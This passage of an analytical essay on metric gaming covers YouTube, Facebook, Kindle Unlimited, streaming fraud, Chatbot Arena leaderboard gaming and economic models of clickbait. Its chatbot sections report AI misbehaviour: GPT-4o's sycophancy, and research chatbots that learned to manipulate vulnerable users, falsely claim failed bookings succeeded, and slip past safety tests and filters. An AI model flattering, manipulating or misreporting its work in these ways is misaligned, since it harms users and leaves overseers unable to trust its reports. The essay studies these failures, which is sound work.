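| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank answer scores higher until approval counts for a third of the total, after which the flattering answer does, although neither answer has changed. Adding a useful signal can therefore do harm if it reduces the weight given to another one.

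OpenAI considered the votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, though a thumbs-up is more ambiguous. The company also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It has not published a test of the same update without the new vote signal, so its explanation is an informed judgement about several changes made at once.

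#### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it.

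The company released the model despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because one of the things it measured was thumbs-up votes, which the update had partly trained the model to collect. A model that had learned to win votes by flattering users could pass the test the same way. YouTube's tests of its watch-time model had a similar weakness. OpenAI also had separate evidence from its testers, but their vague feeling was hard to weigh against a measured improvement. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that strange models are common during development and that testers can easily doubt their own impressions.

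By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This is a sensible aim, but the company did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

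### Return visits as a target

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation, which The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, and that the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

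This adds to OpenAI's account without contradicting it. OpenAI had said that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but attributed the release only to positive signals from users. If the Times is right, OpenAI used return visits to help choose which model to release, whether or not it also used them in the training reward.

The Times also found that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. That was a month before the update, so restoring the previous version is unlikely to have solved the whole problem. The Decoder reports that the investigation documented 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to the chatbot, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because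 some of its hundreds of millions of users would have fallen ill anyway.

Comparisons between answers played a larger part in training than OpenAI's two accounts suggest. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users such comparisons millions of times a day. Staff called training on the results "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that had received a lot of this training did not improve appreciably on internal tests of science or reasoning. This shows that a chatbot can become more popular without becoming more capable, although people can have good reasons to prefer one of two equally correct answers, such as its clarity.

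The pressure to keep users grew later in the year. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The Decoder reports that the newer GPT-5 was not connecting emotionally enough with users, and that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a "code red" memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed other projects, including advertising.

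OpenAI and its critics differ mainly on what a return visit means. In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, the company said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it tracks whether people return, which it considers a sign of usefulness. That is often true, as with a good dictionary, but people also return to someone who flatters them, and a count of daily users includes both kinds of return.

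### Learning whom to manipulate

Researchers had studied this risk before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with the simulated users, trained it on their votes on its answers, and repeated the process.

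The conversations came from four situations. Users treated the chatbot as a sort of therapist and told it about temptations such as drug use, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, asked political questions, or wanted to book tickets. The researchers deliberately made the feedback exploitable. For instance, a simulated user who wanted to take drugs would approve if the chatbot encouraged it.

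Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking chatbot's software returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to vote against a chatbot that admitted it, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. It also tried to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. Each user came with a short description, which made the exploitable ones seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could do so even when the descriptions did not reveal who was gullible, as long as some other trait distinguished the two groups.

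Suppose, to simplify, that 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 98% approval, while one that gives harmful encouragement only to the 2% earns 100%. Training rewards this targeting even though it adds only two percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

#### The safeguards that failed

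Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But the models did better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have believed the remedy had worked.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly before training on the rest. This often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot more often discouraged people from travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. None of the variations tried, which were stricter instructions, a five-point scale of harm and training against the rejected answers, was clearly the best.

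Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to reveal the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The test questions lacked the cues that the model had learned to associate with exploitable users.

The researchers also had some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

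The main objection to the experiment is that its users were simulated, and that the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users through ordinary training, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small minority would be enough. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study makes the mechanism more credible, though wrong answers to test questions are far less serious than encouraging drug use.

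A real chatbot would also need clues about which users it could exploit. Conversations supply plenty, especially if the chatbot remembers earlier ones.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a company, politician or influencer trains a model to beat rivals. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini then chose between two messages about the same subject.

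The simplest method trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and they used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the messages against the source material for false claims.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but each pair combines results from different experiments. The sales figure comes from one training method and the deception figure from a second, while the two election figures come from different models. The table groups results by model and uses only the second method. Messages count as misleading if they contain misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other tasks.

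| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

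In five of the six rows, the model became more popular and more misleading. The largest headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is the increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row. The other model's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. Some of the errors were small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. In one sales pitch, the model made up a silicone case for a watch.

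Deception also explains only part of the success. In the first row, the extra misleading pitches were 0.32% of the total. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, they would have raised the win rate by only 0.32 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. For Qwen on social media, deception could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as a livelier style. A company might therefore be able to keep much of the benefit without the deception if it could filter out false claims better than Williams and colleagues filtered out manipulation.

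El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age, education and income instead of by short biographies. The models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harms that appear therefore depend on how the researchers describe the imaginary audience.

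Real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. This test covered only sales, and it measured how persuasive the descriptions were, not whether real buyers reward false ones. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. GPT-4o-mini, playing a customer, could not return a watch case that had been falsely described.

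### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

In these experiments the software found ways to win approval without anyone asking it to deceive, but companies can also look for such ways deliberately. The best-known place to do so is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. Contrary Research's *LMArena* describes how it grew from an academic side project into a company, now called Arena.

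A visitor to LMArena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that only votes cast before the site reveals the chatbots' names count towards the ranking.

A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, because a chatbot that faced weak opponents would do better than one that faced strong ones. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. It looks for the ratings, *R*, that best fit all the votes under the formula

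P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

This is the same formula as the one for preferred answers, but on a different scale. A 100-point lead means A should win 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. The method can rank chatbots that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of opponents connects them.

The Arena pays nothing for a high rank, but the attention it brings from journalists, customers and investors can be worth a great deal to a company selling AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking's considerable influence on the press, the industry and academic research. It also shows how closely companies compete. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with another model.

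#### Meta's experimental model

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that others could download. A version of one model, Maverick, reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users of the public version were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* explains that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the votes.

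Meta had entered a different model, labelled "experimental". The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats Meta's description of it as "optimized for conversationality". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the public version, which ranked far lower. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made clearer that Meta had customised the model for human preference.

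Meta had not faked any votes, and the label was accurate but incomplete. This was still gaming, because the rating was for a model that the public could not use. Whether emojis and a chatty manner make an answer worse is partly a matter of taste.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The Arena let companies see the results and publish only the one they chose. Testing unreleased models was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, alongside about 400 public models.

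A company can gain from this even if all its versions are identical. Suppose that each of 27 copies has a true rating of 1200 and receives 1,000 votes against equally good opponents. The typical random error in its percentage of wins is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, which is worth about 11 rating points. One copy tested alone has a 16% chance of scoring at least 11 points too high. Among 27 copies, the chance that at least one does so is

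1 − 0.84²⁷ = 99%.

On average, the highest of 27 such scores is 2.0 typical errors above the truth, so the company would publish a rating of about

1200 + 2.0 × 11 = 1222.

It would have gained 22 points by luck and selection alone. A rival that tested an equally good model only once would expect to stay at 1200.

Singh and colleagues tried a smaller version of this on the real Arena by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The researchers had not seen the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained. Cohere competes with the companies they criticised, which the study discloses.

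#### The Arena's reply

Arena answered that the differences between the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. This is true, since each score could easily have been 20 points too high or too low, but it does not answer the complaint. A company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from this kind of error.

The Arena had a stronger objection to the study's simulations, which it said relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. The size of the gain depends on that assumption. Singh and colleagues gave a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used above gives a similar figure, 14.

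This advantage also fades as new votes arrive. If the winner of the 27 tests had 1,000 lucky votes and then received 9,000 fresh ones, its combined rating would be only about 2 points too high. But real differences between versions last. If the 27 versions' true ratings typically differed from their average by 20 points, the highest-scoring version would lead that average by about 46 points, of which around 35 would be a real and lasting advantage with voters.

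The Arena defends such an advantage, and The Decoder quotes its reply that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This reasoning holds if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. But if those preferences are a proxy for helpfulness, the company may have selected the version with the most appealing manner instead of the most helpful one, as seems to have happened with Meta's experimental model.

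Training data caused a similar dispute. Companies receive many of the questions that people ask their models on the Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. The Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not measure the gain on the Arena itself. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the Arena's, but the gain might not be as large with human voters.

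The Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some companies knew of the option.

#### The new rules

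Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a small number of private tests at once, perhaps three. The Arena adopted neither proposal. Instead, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release.

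By April 2026 the rule was broader but less precise. In Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that collected votes before its release is preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. Arena also publishes a list of models it has retired from the contests, which meets another of the study's complaints.

A company that wants its score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The Arena removes the model if the two differ, a rule that would have led to the removal of Meta's experimental version. The April policy also let companies choose the system prompt for a public model's test, and that prompt could instruct the model to be friendlier. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in the version online in October 2026, omits that permission but does not forbid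 the practice.

The October policy still allows companies to test several private versions, receive the results in confidence and withdraw any version before its test is complete.

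## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases a company wanted something it could not easily measure and counted something else instead.

| Case | What the company wanted | What it counted | The gap | Who or what exploited it | Was it against the rules? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Happier viewers | Minutes watched | Filler adds minutes | Some creators | Not for padding | Viewers |
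| Facebook | Meaningful contact | Comments, reshares and reactions | Quarrels and bait score well | Publishers, parties, page networks | Often not | Users, calmer publishers |
| Kindle Unlimited | Books that subscribers enjoy | Borrows, later pages read | Splitting a book multiplies borrows; skipping counts as reading | Some authors, scammers | Yes for fake reading; apparently not for splitting | Other authors |
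| Music streaming | Music people want to hear | Plays of about 30 seconds or more | Bots count as listeners; short tracks earn as much as long ones | Michael Smith, suppliers of noise | Yes for bots; not for short tracks | Other musicians |
| Payment for views | Posts worth seeing | Views, likes and replies | Pity, shock and invented news get responses | Owners of AI channels and pages, reply farmers | Sometimes | Viewers, other creators |
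| Chatbots | Helpful answers | Votes and return visits | Flattery wins votes | The training process, companies testing many versions | No clear rule at the time | Users, rival companies |

Whether someone broke a rule is a poor guide to whether they did harm. An author who split a novel into 20 parts apparently broke no rule, but still took money from other authors, as did a scammer who used fake page reads.

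### A model of quality and tricks

If one accepts its simplifications, a mathematical model can show what the same creators would have made under a different metric, which case histories cannot. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) treats creators as players in a game. Each of *P* creators makes one item and chooses its quality, *w*_costly, and its use of tricks, *w*_cheap. A trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as an insulting tone.

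In a version of the model based on Twitter, the formulas are

engagement = *w*_costly + *w*_cheap

cost to the creator = *w*_costly + γ × *w*_cheap

benefit to the user = *w*_costly − *w*_cheap / *t* + α.

The number γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement takes less effort with tricks than with quality. The user's tolerance for tricks is *t*. The last term, α, is the user's benefit from an item made with no effort, compared with doing something else.

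The platform shows the user the item with the highest engagement, excluding items with a negative benefit, which the user would refuse. The chosen creator earns 1, and the others earn nothing even though they have already done the work.

Immorlica and her colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own plan. The creators have to choose their mix partly at random, because if one of them always made the same item, a rival could add slightly more to it and win every time.

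#### Why tricks and quality rise together

Suppose there are two creators, and *t* and α equal 1. An item with no quality can contain one unit of tricks before the user refuses it. Beyond that, each extra unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to keep the user. Creators add no more quality than they need, so an item with 0.8 units of tricks has no quality, and an item with 1.5 units of tricks has 0.5 units of quality.

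The model's first result is therefore that the items with the most tricks are also the best made. This fits the familiar case of a carefully researched video with a silly thumbnail. It also means a platform could not remove the items with the most tricks without losing some of the best ones.

#### Why dearer tricks can lower quality

A recommendation is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than that. If tricks are free, the whole budget goes on quality, and the most ambitious item has two units of tricks and one of quality. If tricks cost half as much as quality (γ = 0.5), the same budget has to cover both, and the most ambitious item has only 1.33 units of tricks and 0.33 of quality.

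The model's formulas give these averages for the item that the user sees:

| How the platform chooses | Average quality | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with free tricks | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, with tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |

Average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14 when gaming the ranking takes creators more effort. Immorlica and colleagues see this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

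But in this example the user is slightly better off when tricks are harder to use. The user's benefit rises from 0 to 0.08 because the items contain fewer tricks, even though they also contain less quality. "Quality" in the model means effort that helps the user, not how much the user likes the finished item. A platform that cared about satisfaction would have no reason to make gaming easier in this example.

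#### Why random choice can serve users better

When the platform chooses at random, extra engagement doesn't win a creator more views, so creators stop putting effort into either tricks or quality. The user still gets the benefit of an item made without effort, which is 1 here. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until the user gets little or no benefit.

Immorlica and her colleagues prove this third result for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks and who enjoy effortless items at least a little (α above 0). If α is zero or negative, engagement ranking and random choice both leave users with no benefit. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking does better than random choice in some of their examples and worse in others.

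When users' tolerances differ widely, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Each creator then aims at one group, can expect to win only a small part of the audience, and so invests little. When all users have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

### How far to trust the model

In Immorlica and her colleagues' model, users know how much they will enjoy an item before they accept it. Clickbait works because people do not know this before they click. For clicks, the researchers therefore reinterpret a refusal as the user quitting the platform. This fits adults who leave when annoyed better than it fits the three-year-olds who watched Elsagate videos.

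The limit of one item per creator matters even more for AI slop, because people who make slop usually post hundreds of items. If a feed chose videos at random, a channel with 1,000 videos would get 1,000 times as many views as a channel with one, so the third result is not a good reason to fight slop with a random feed.

The empirical test covers only the first result. Milli and others had asked 1,730 people about the top ten tweets in their personalised Twitter feed and in a chronological one. Immorlica and her colleagues used how angry a tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, to represent tricks, and the number of favourites to represent quality. Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, but the link was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed,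 the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

Favourites are an engagement metric, which makes them a strange measure of quality in a study of how engagement misleads. If anger makes people press the heart, angry tweets will have more favourites even when they are no better than calm ones. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also went with more favourites, so the pattern may just mean that emotional tweets get a bigger response. The 0.13 is also higher than the figure for political tweets alone (0.09) or non-political tweets alone (0.05) in the same feed, so part of it must come from differences between the two kinds of tweet. The data are consistent with the model, but they would also be consistent with angry tweets having no extra quality.

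### Models without tricks

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) modelled the competition for exposure without separating quality from tricks, in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*. They found that the variety of what creators make depends strongly on how much the algorithm explores, meaning how often it tries items it is unsure about. They suggest running such models before launch to see what an algorithm would encourage people to produce.

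*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) presents a newer model in which creators choose only how hard to work. Quality equals ability times effort, and creators value attention for its own sake or for the sponsorship it brings. The platform earns money from adverts and decides whose work each viewer sees.

Even here, the most profitable algorithm shows some people things they do not want, by design. Suppose 1,000 football fans each lose a cent's worth of time on a cookery video. The larger audience encourages the cook to make a better video, which is worth 3 cents more to each of 1,000 cookery fans. In total, the football fans lose $10 and the cookery fans gain $30, and the platform can turn part of that gain into extra advertising. In the model, only very able creators get this extra audience from outside their own subject.

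The algorithm also creates what the economists call an attention cliff, where creators below a certain ability get no audience and those just above it get a substantial one. A creator whose views suddenly collapse may therefore have fallen below the threshold, even if nobody penalised them and no rival gamed the system. Likewise, an irrelevant recommendation does not prove that somebody tricked the recommender.

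Bad recommendations have different sources in the two models because the models start from different assumptions. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators make their own items worse to do well in a ranking that the platform applies mechanically, whereas in the 2026 model the platform knowingly sacrifices some viewers' time. The table of cases contains much more evidence of creators' tricks than of such choices by platforms, partly because outsiders can see a padded video but not a company's reasons for recommending it.

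### When an exploit pays

Neither model includes the risk of getting caught. A simple condition does. Let *r* be the pay for one unit of the exploit, such as a thousand fake plays, and *c* the cost of producing it. Let *d* be the chance that the platform detects it and withholds the pay, and *L* any further loss when that happens, such as a closed account or a fine. The exploit is profitable on average if

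*r*(1 − *d*) > *c* + *dL*,

which is the same as

*d* < (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *L*).

The second form gives the highest chance of detection at which the exploit still pays.

#### A fraud

Michael Smith's claim of $12 million from 4 billion plays gives an *r* of $3 per thousand plays. The US Department of Justice's indictment alleges that he put more than $1.3 million into debit cards for his bot accounts between about 2020 and 2023, or about 33 cents per thousand plays. The AI music company's 15% adds 45 cents. In June 2019 Smith reported paying 10% to the promoter who worked with him, which adds 30 cents. His costs, *c*, therefore come to roughly $1.08 per thousand plays, excluding his cloud computers and the people he paid to open accounts.

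If detection had cost him only the pay for the detected plays, he could have lost up to 64% of them and still made a profit:

(3 − 1.08) / 3 = 0.64.

A further loss of $10 for every thousand detected plays would have cut this to 15%:

(3 − 1.08) / (3 + 10) = 0.15.

Distributors and streaming services suspected Smith from 2018, so *d* was not negligible. But for years the worst that happened to him was that he lost some music or some payments, so *L* stayed low. Prosecutors were in effect arguing about *L* when they told the court that leniency would signal that "streaming fraud will not result in meaningful punishment", as Attack of the Fanboy reports. Smith had faced up to five years in prison, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Man makes $8m using bots to stream his AI-generated music*. His 18-month sentence raises *L* for the next fraudster only to the extent that the fraudster expects to be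 prosecuted.

The condition understates the fraudster's risk because it treats each unit's chance of detection as independent, when one suspicious account can lead investigators to thousands of others.

#### A legal exploit

A mass-produced AI video is legal, and for a long time its maker faced little risk of losing the money it earned. With *d* at zero, the condition becomes *r* > *c*. The earlier Short that earned 90 cents meets this condition if software makes it for 10 cents, but not if a person makes it for $60.

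Once YouTube starts to withhold pay from such videos, *d* is no longer zero. YouTube would have to catch more than 89% of the videos to make them unprofitable if the owner had nothing else to lose, but only 14% if each detected video put $5 of the owner's other income at risk. The same penalty therefore deters an established creator with a valuable channel much more than someone who can open another channel the next day.

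#### What generative AI changes

Economists have begun to include the fall in costs in their models. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) gives human work a cost of *c* and a quality of 1. AI work costs δ*c*, where δ is between 0 and 1, and its quality can be higher or lower than 1. For the Short, δ is 0.10/60, or about 0.002. At 4.5 cents per thousand views, the handmade Short needs 1.3 million views to cover its cost and the AI version needs about 2,200, so the AI version can be profitable even if it is much worse.

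Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, goes further and sets the cost of AI content at zero. Creators who use AI have no control over what kind of content they get. The more of one kind there is, the less each item earns. If *p* is the size of the audience for a kind of content and *q* the amount available, pay per item is proportional to

(*p*/*q*)^α,

where α is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast pay falls. If α is one half, four times as many items for the same audience will halve the pay for each.

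Lower pay drives out people whose costs exceed the new rate, but not spammers, because an item that cost nothing to make is still worth posting at half the price. In Chaimanowong's model, most creators end up using AI, which floods some subjects and neglects others, and the platform suffers because people engage less. This result assumes that nobody can tell AI content from human work. If viewers could recognise and avoid slop, human creators would keep more of their income.

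AI helped Smith differently. The AI songs lowered *d* because he could spread the fake plays more thinly. "I need enough content so I don't overrun each song", he told an associate in May 2019. The shares he paid to the AI music company and the promoter added about 75 cents to the cost of every thousand plays, whereas the songs he had written himself cost him nothing extra. Under the contract's minimum payment of $2,000 for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, each AI song cost between 20 cents and $2, and he could hardly have hired musicians at that price.

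### Whether software or people found the gap

The fast.ai textbook claimed that both algorithms and people exploit metrics. In the royalty cases, people rather than algorithms exploited the metric, because a formula for dividing money does not learn.

The GPT-4o update is the clearest case in which nobody seems to have exploited the metric on purpose. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model, or that any group of users set out to create one. Training raised the reward, and flattery was one way to raise it. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots also learned to manipulate simulated users without being told to, which makes this explanation more plausible.

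On Facebook it is harder to tell whether the ranking or the behaviour came first. The 2018 score favoured quarrels that people would have had anyway, and the Polish party says it made its posts more negative in response. But people were posting engagement bait before the score existed. The owners of AI image pages rely both on producing many variations and on Facebook's ranking to select the ones that spread.

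People who find an exploit tend to talk about it, which makes it easier to detect. They sell guides on Telegram, teach lessons on YouTube and complain on authors' forums, where a company can see what they say. When an algorithm finds an exploit, there is no such discussion to monitor, so the company has to know what behaviour to test for, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

### Counting effort or presence

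Some metrics require a person to do something, such as write a comment. Others, such as YouTube's minutes, Spotify's plays and Amazon's pages, depend to some degree on a video, song or page simply being left open. Filler, sleeping listeners and bots can inflate these counts because they don't distinguish a person paying attention from an unattended device.

Facebook's score gave the most points for actions that take effort, such as commenting. Effort is probably better evidence that people care than watching is, because people can keep watching when they are bored. But people also make an effort when they are angry, and an insult is one of the most reliable ways to get someone to comment, so a score based on effort can also reward provocation.

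Engagement is harder to fake when it takes more effort. A bot can play a song all night for almost nothing, while faking a thoughtful comment used to require a person. Language models have removed much of that protection, as the automated replies on X show. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer never had much protection, since it takes only one tap.

### Shared pools

On Kindle Unlimited and the music services, an exploiter's gain comes mostly out of other suppliers' pay. Each supplier loses very little, but the total is fairly easy to calculate, and a court could order Smith to forfeit a precise sum.

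Nobody could calculate a comparable figure for the minutes that viewers lost to padded videos, or for the harm done by a flattering answer, because those losses are not in money and nobody records them. The victims are also not organised. People who sat through a slow introduction have usually forgotten it by the next day, whereas authors and musicians have professional bodies with a direct financial interest in stopping fake use.

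Attention is partly like a shared pool, even where no money changes hands. Only one post can be at the top of a feed, and only one chatbot can be first on the Arena. When Meta entered its experimental model, the companies it overtook lost publicity. But total attention can grow. If YouTube Shorts keep people on their phones for another ten minutes, that time may come from sleep or reading instead of from other creators' videos.

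### How long the harm stayed hidden

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was visible on screen and they could post examples. The strange AI images on Facebook were just as easy to see. The fake page reads on Kindle Unlimited took longer to notice, but the press was describing them within nine months of the change in payment.

Problems take much longer to come to light when the evidence lies in a comparison between many people. A single angry thread on Facebook proves nothing about the ranking. Facebook's own researchers had relevant data within a year of the 2018 change, but the public didn't learn of it until 2021. Smith's play counts looked normal for each song, and he operated for about seven years. The claim that YouTube drew viewers to extreme content before 2019 may never be properly tested, because the company holds the records.

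Finding one problem quickly can also hide another that develops more slowly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model in less than a week, but dependence on a chatbot builds up over many conversations, each of which may look harmless.

### Is it only supply meeting demand?

Much of what critics call gaming could be ordinary commerce, and the critics could simply dislike other people's taste. People evidently like long videos, short stories, rain sounds and pictures of giraffe-shaped houses, and creators who notice this supply them, as any shopkeeper would.

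Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, people with the ranked feed consistently return substantially more over the long run. This is evidence that the ranking does more than fool people, since one would otherwise expect more of them to give up on it. The article also notes that the most engaging content on many platforms is often clickbait, spam or scams, so people may keep returning to a ranked feed despite some of what it promotes.

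*Clickbait vs. Quality* helps explain a limit of such experiments. When a platform gives a small group of users a chronological feed, creators keep making posts for the ranked feed that everyone else sees, so the experiment compares two ways of sorting the same posts. It cannot show what creators would have made if the platform had never ranked by engagement, which is the subject of the model's comparison with random choice.

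What people say they want differs from what their behaviour suggests, at least for politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a preregistered randomised experiment on Twitter. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. People may claim nobler tastes than they have, so stated preferences are not conclusive either. But the result makes it hard to treat every reply to a hostile post as a sign that the user wants more of them.

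The objection fits some of the cases very well. Matt Farley's songs about poop reach children who asked for them. Cody Ko's longer videos held his viewers better. An AI-written romance that someone finishes and enjoys has met a demand, whatever the quality of its prose. The metric rewarded all of these, but that alone does not make them gaming.

It does not fit the frauds at all. Bots played Smith's "Zygotic Washstands", so its streams did not show that anyone wanted to hear it, and nobody wanted to read the middle pages of a 3,000-page scam book.

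In other cases the demand is real, but for something slightly different from what the creator supplied. People who play rain sounds at night want to sleep, and they gain nothing from having the rain cut into 32-second tracks. Readers wanted the novel rather than 20 instalments of it. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so they have no reason to object to the split, although it costs other suppliers a good deal. Someone who clicks on a report that the port of Mykolaiv has been destroyed wants news, and would presumably not have clicked on the same video if it had been labelled honestly.

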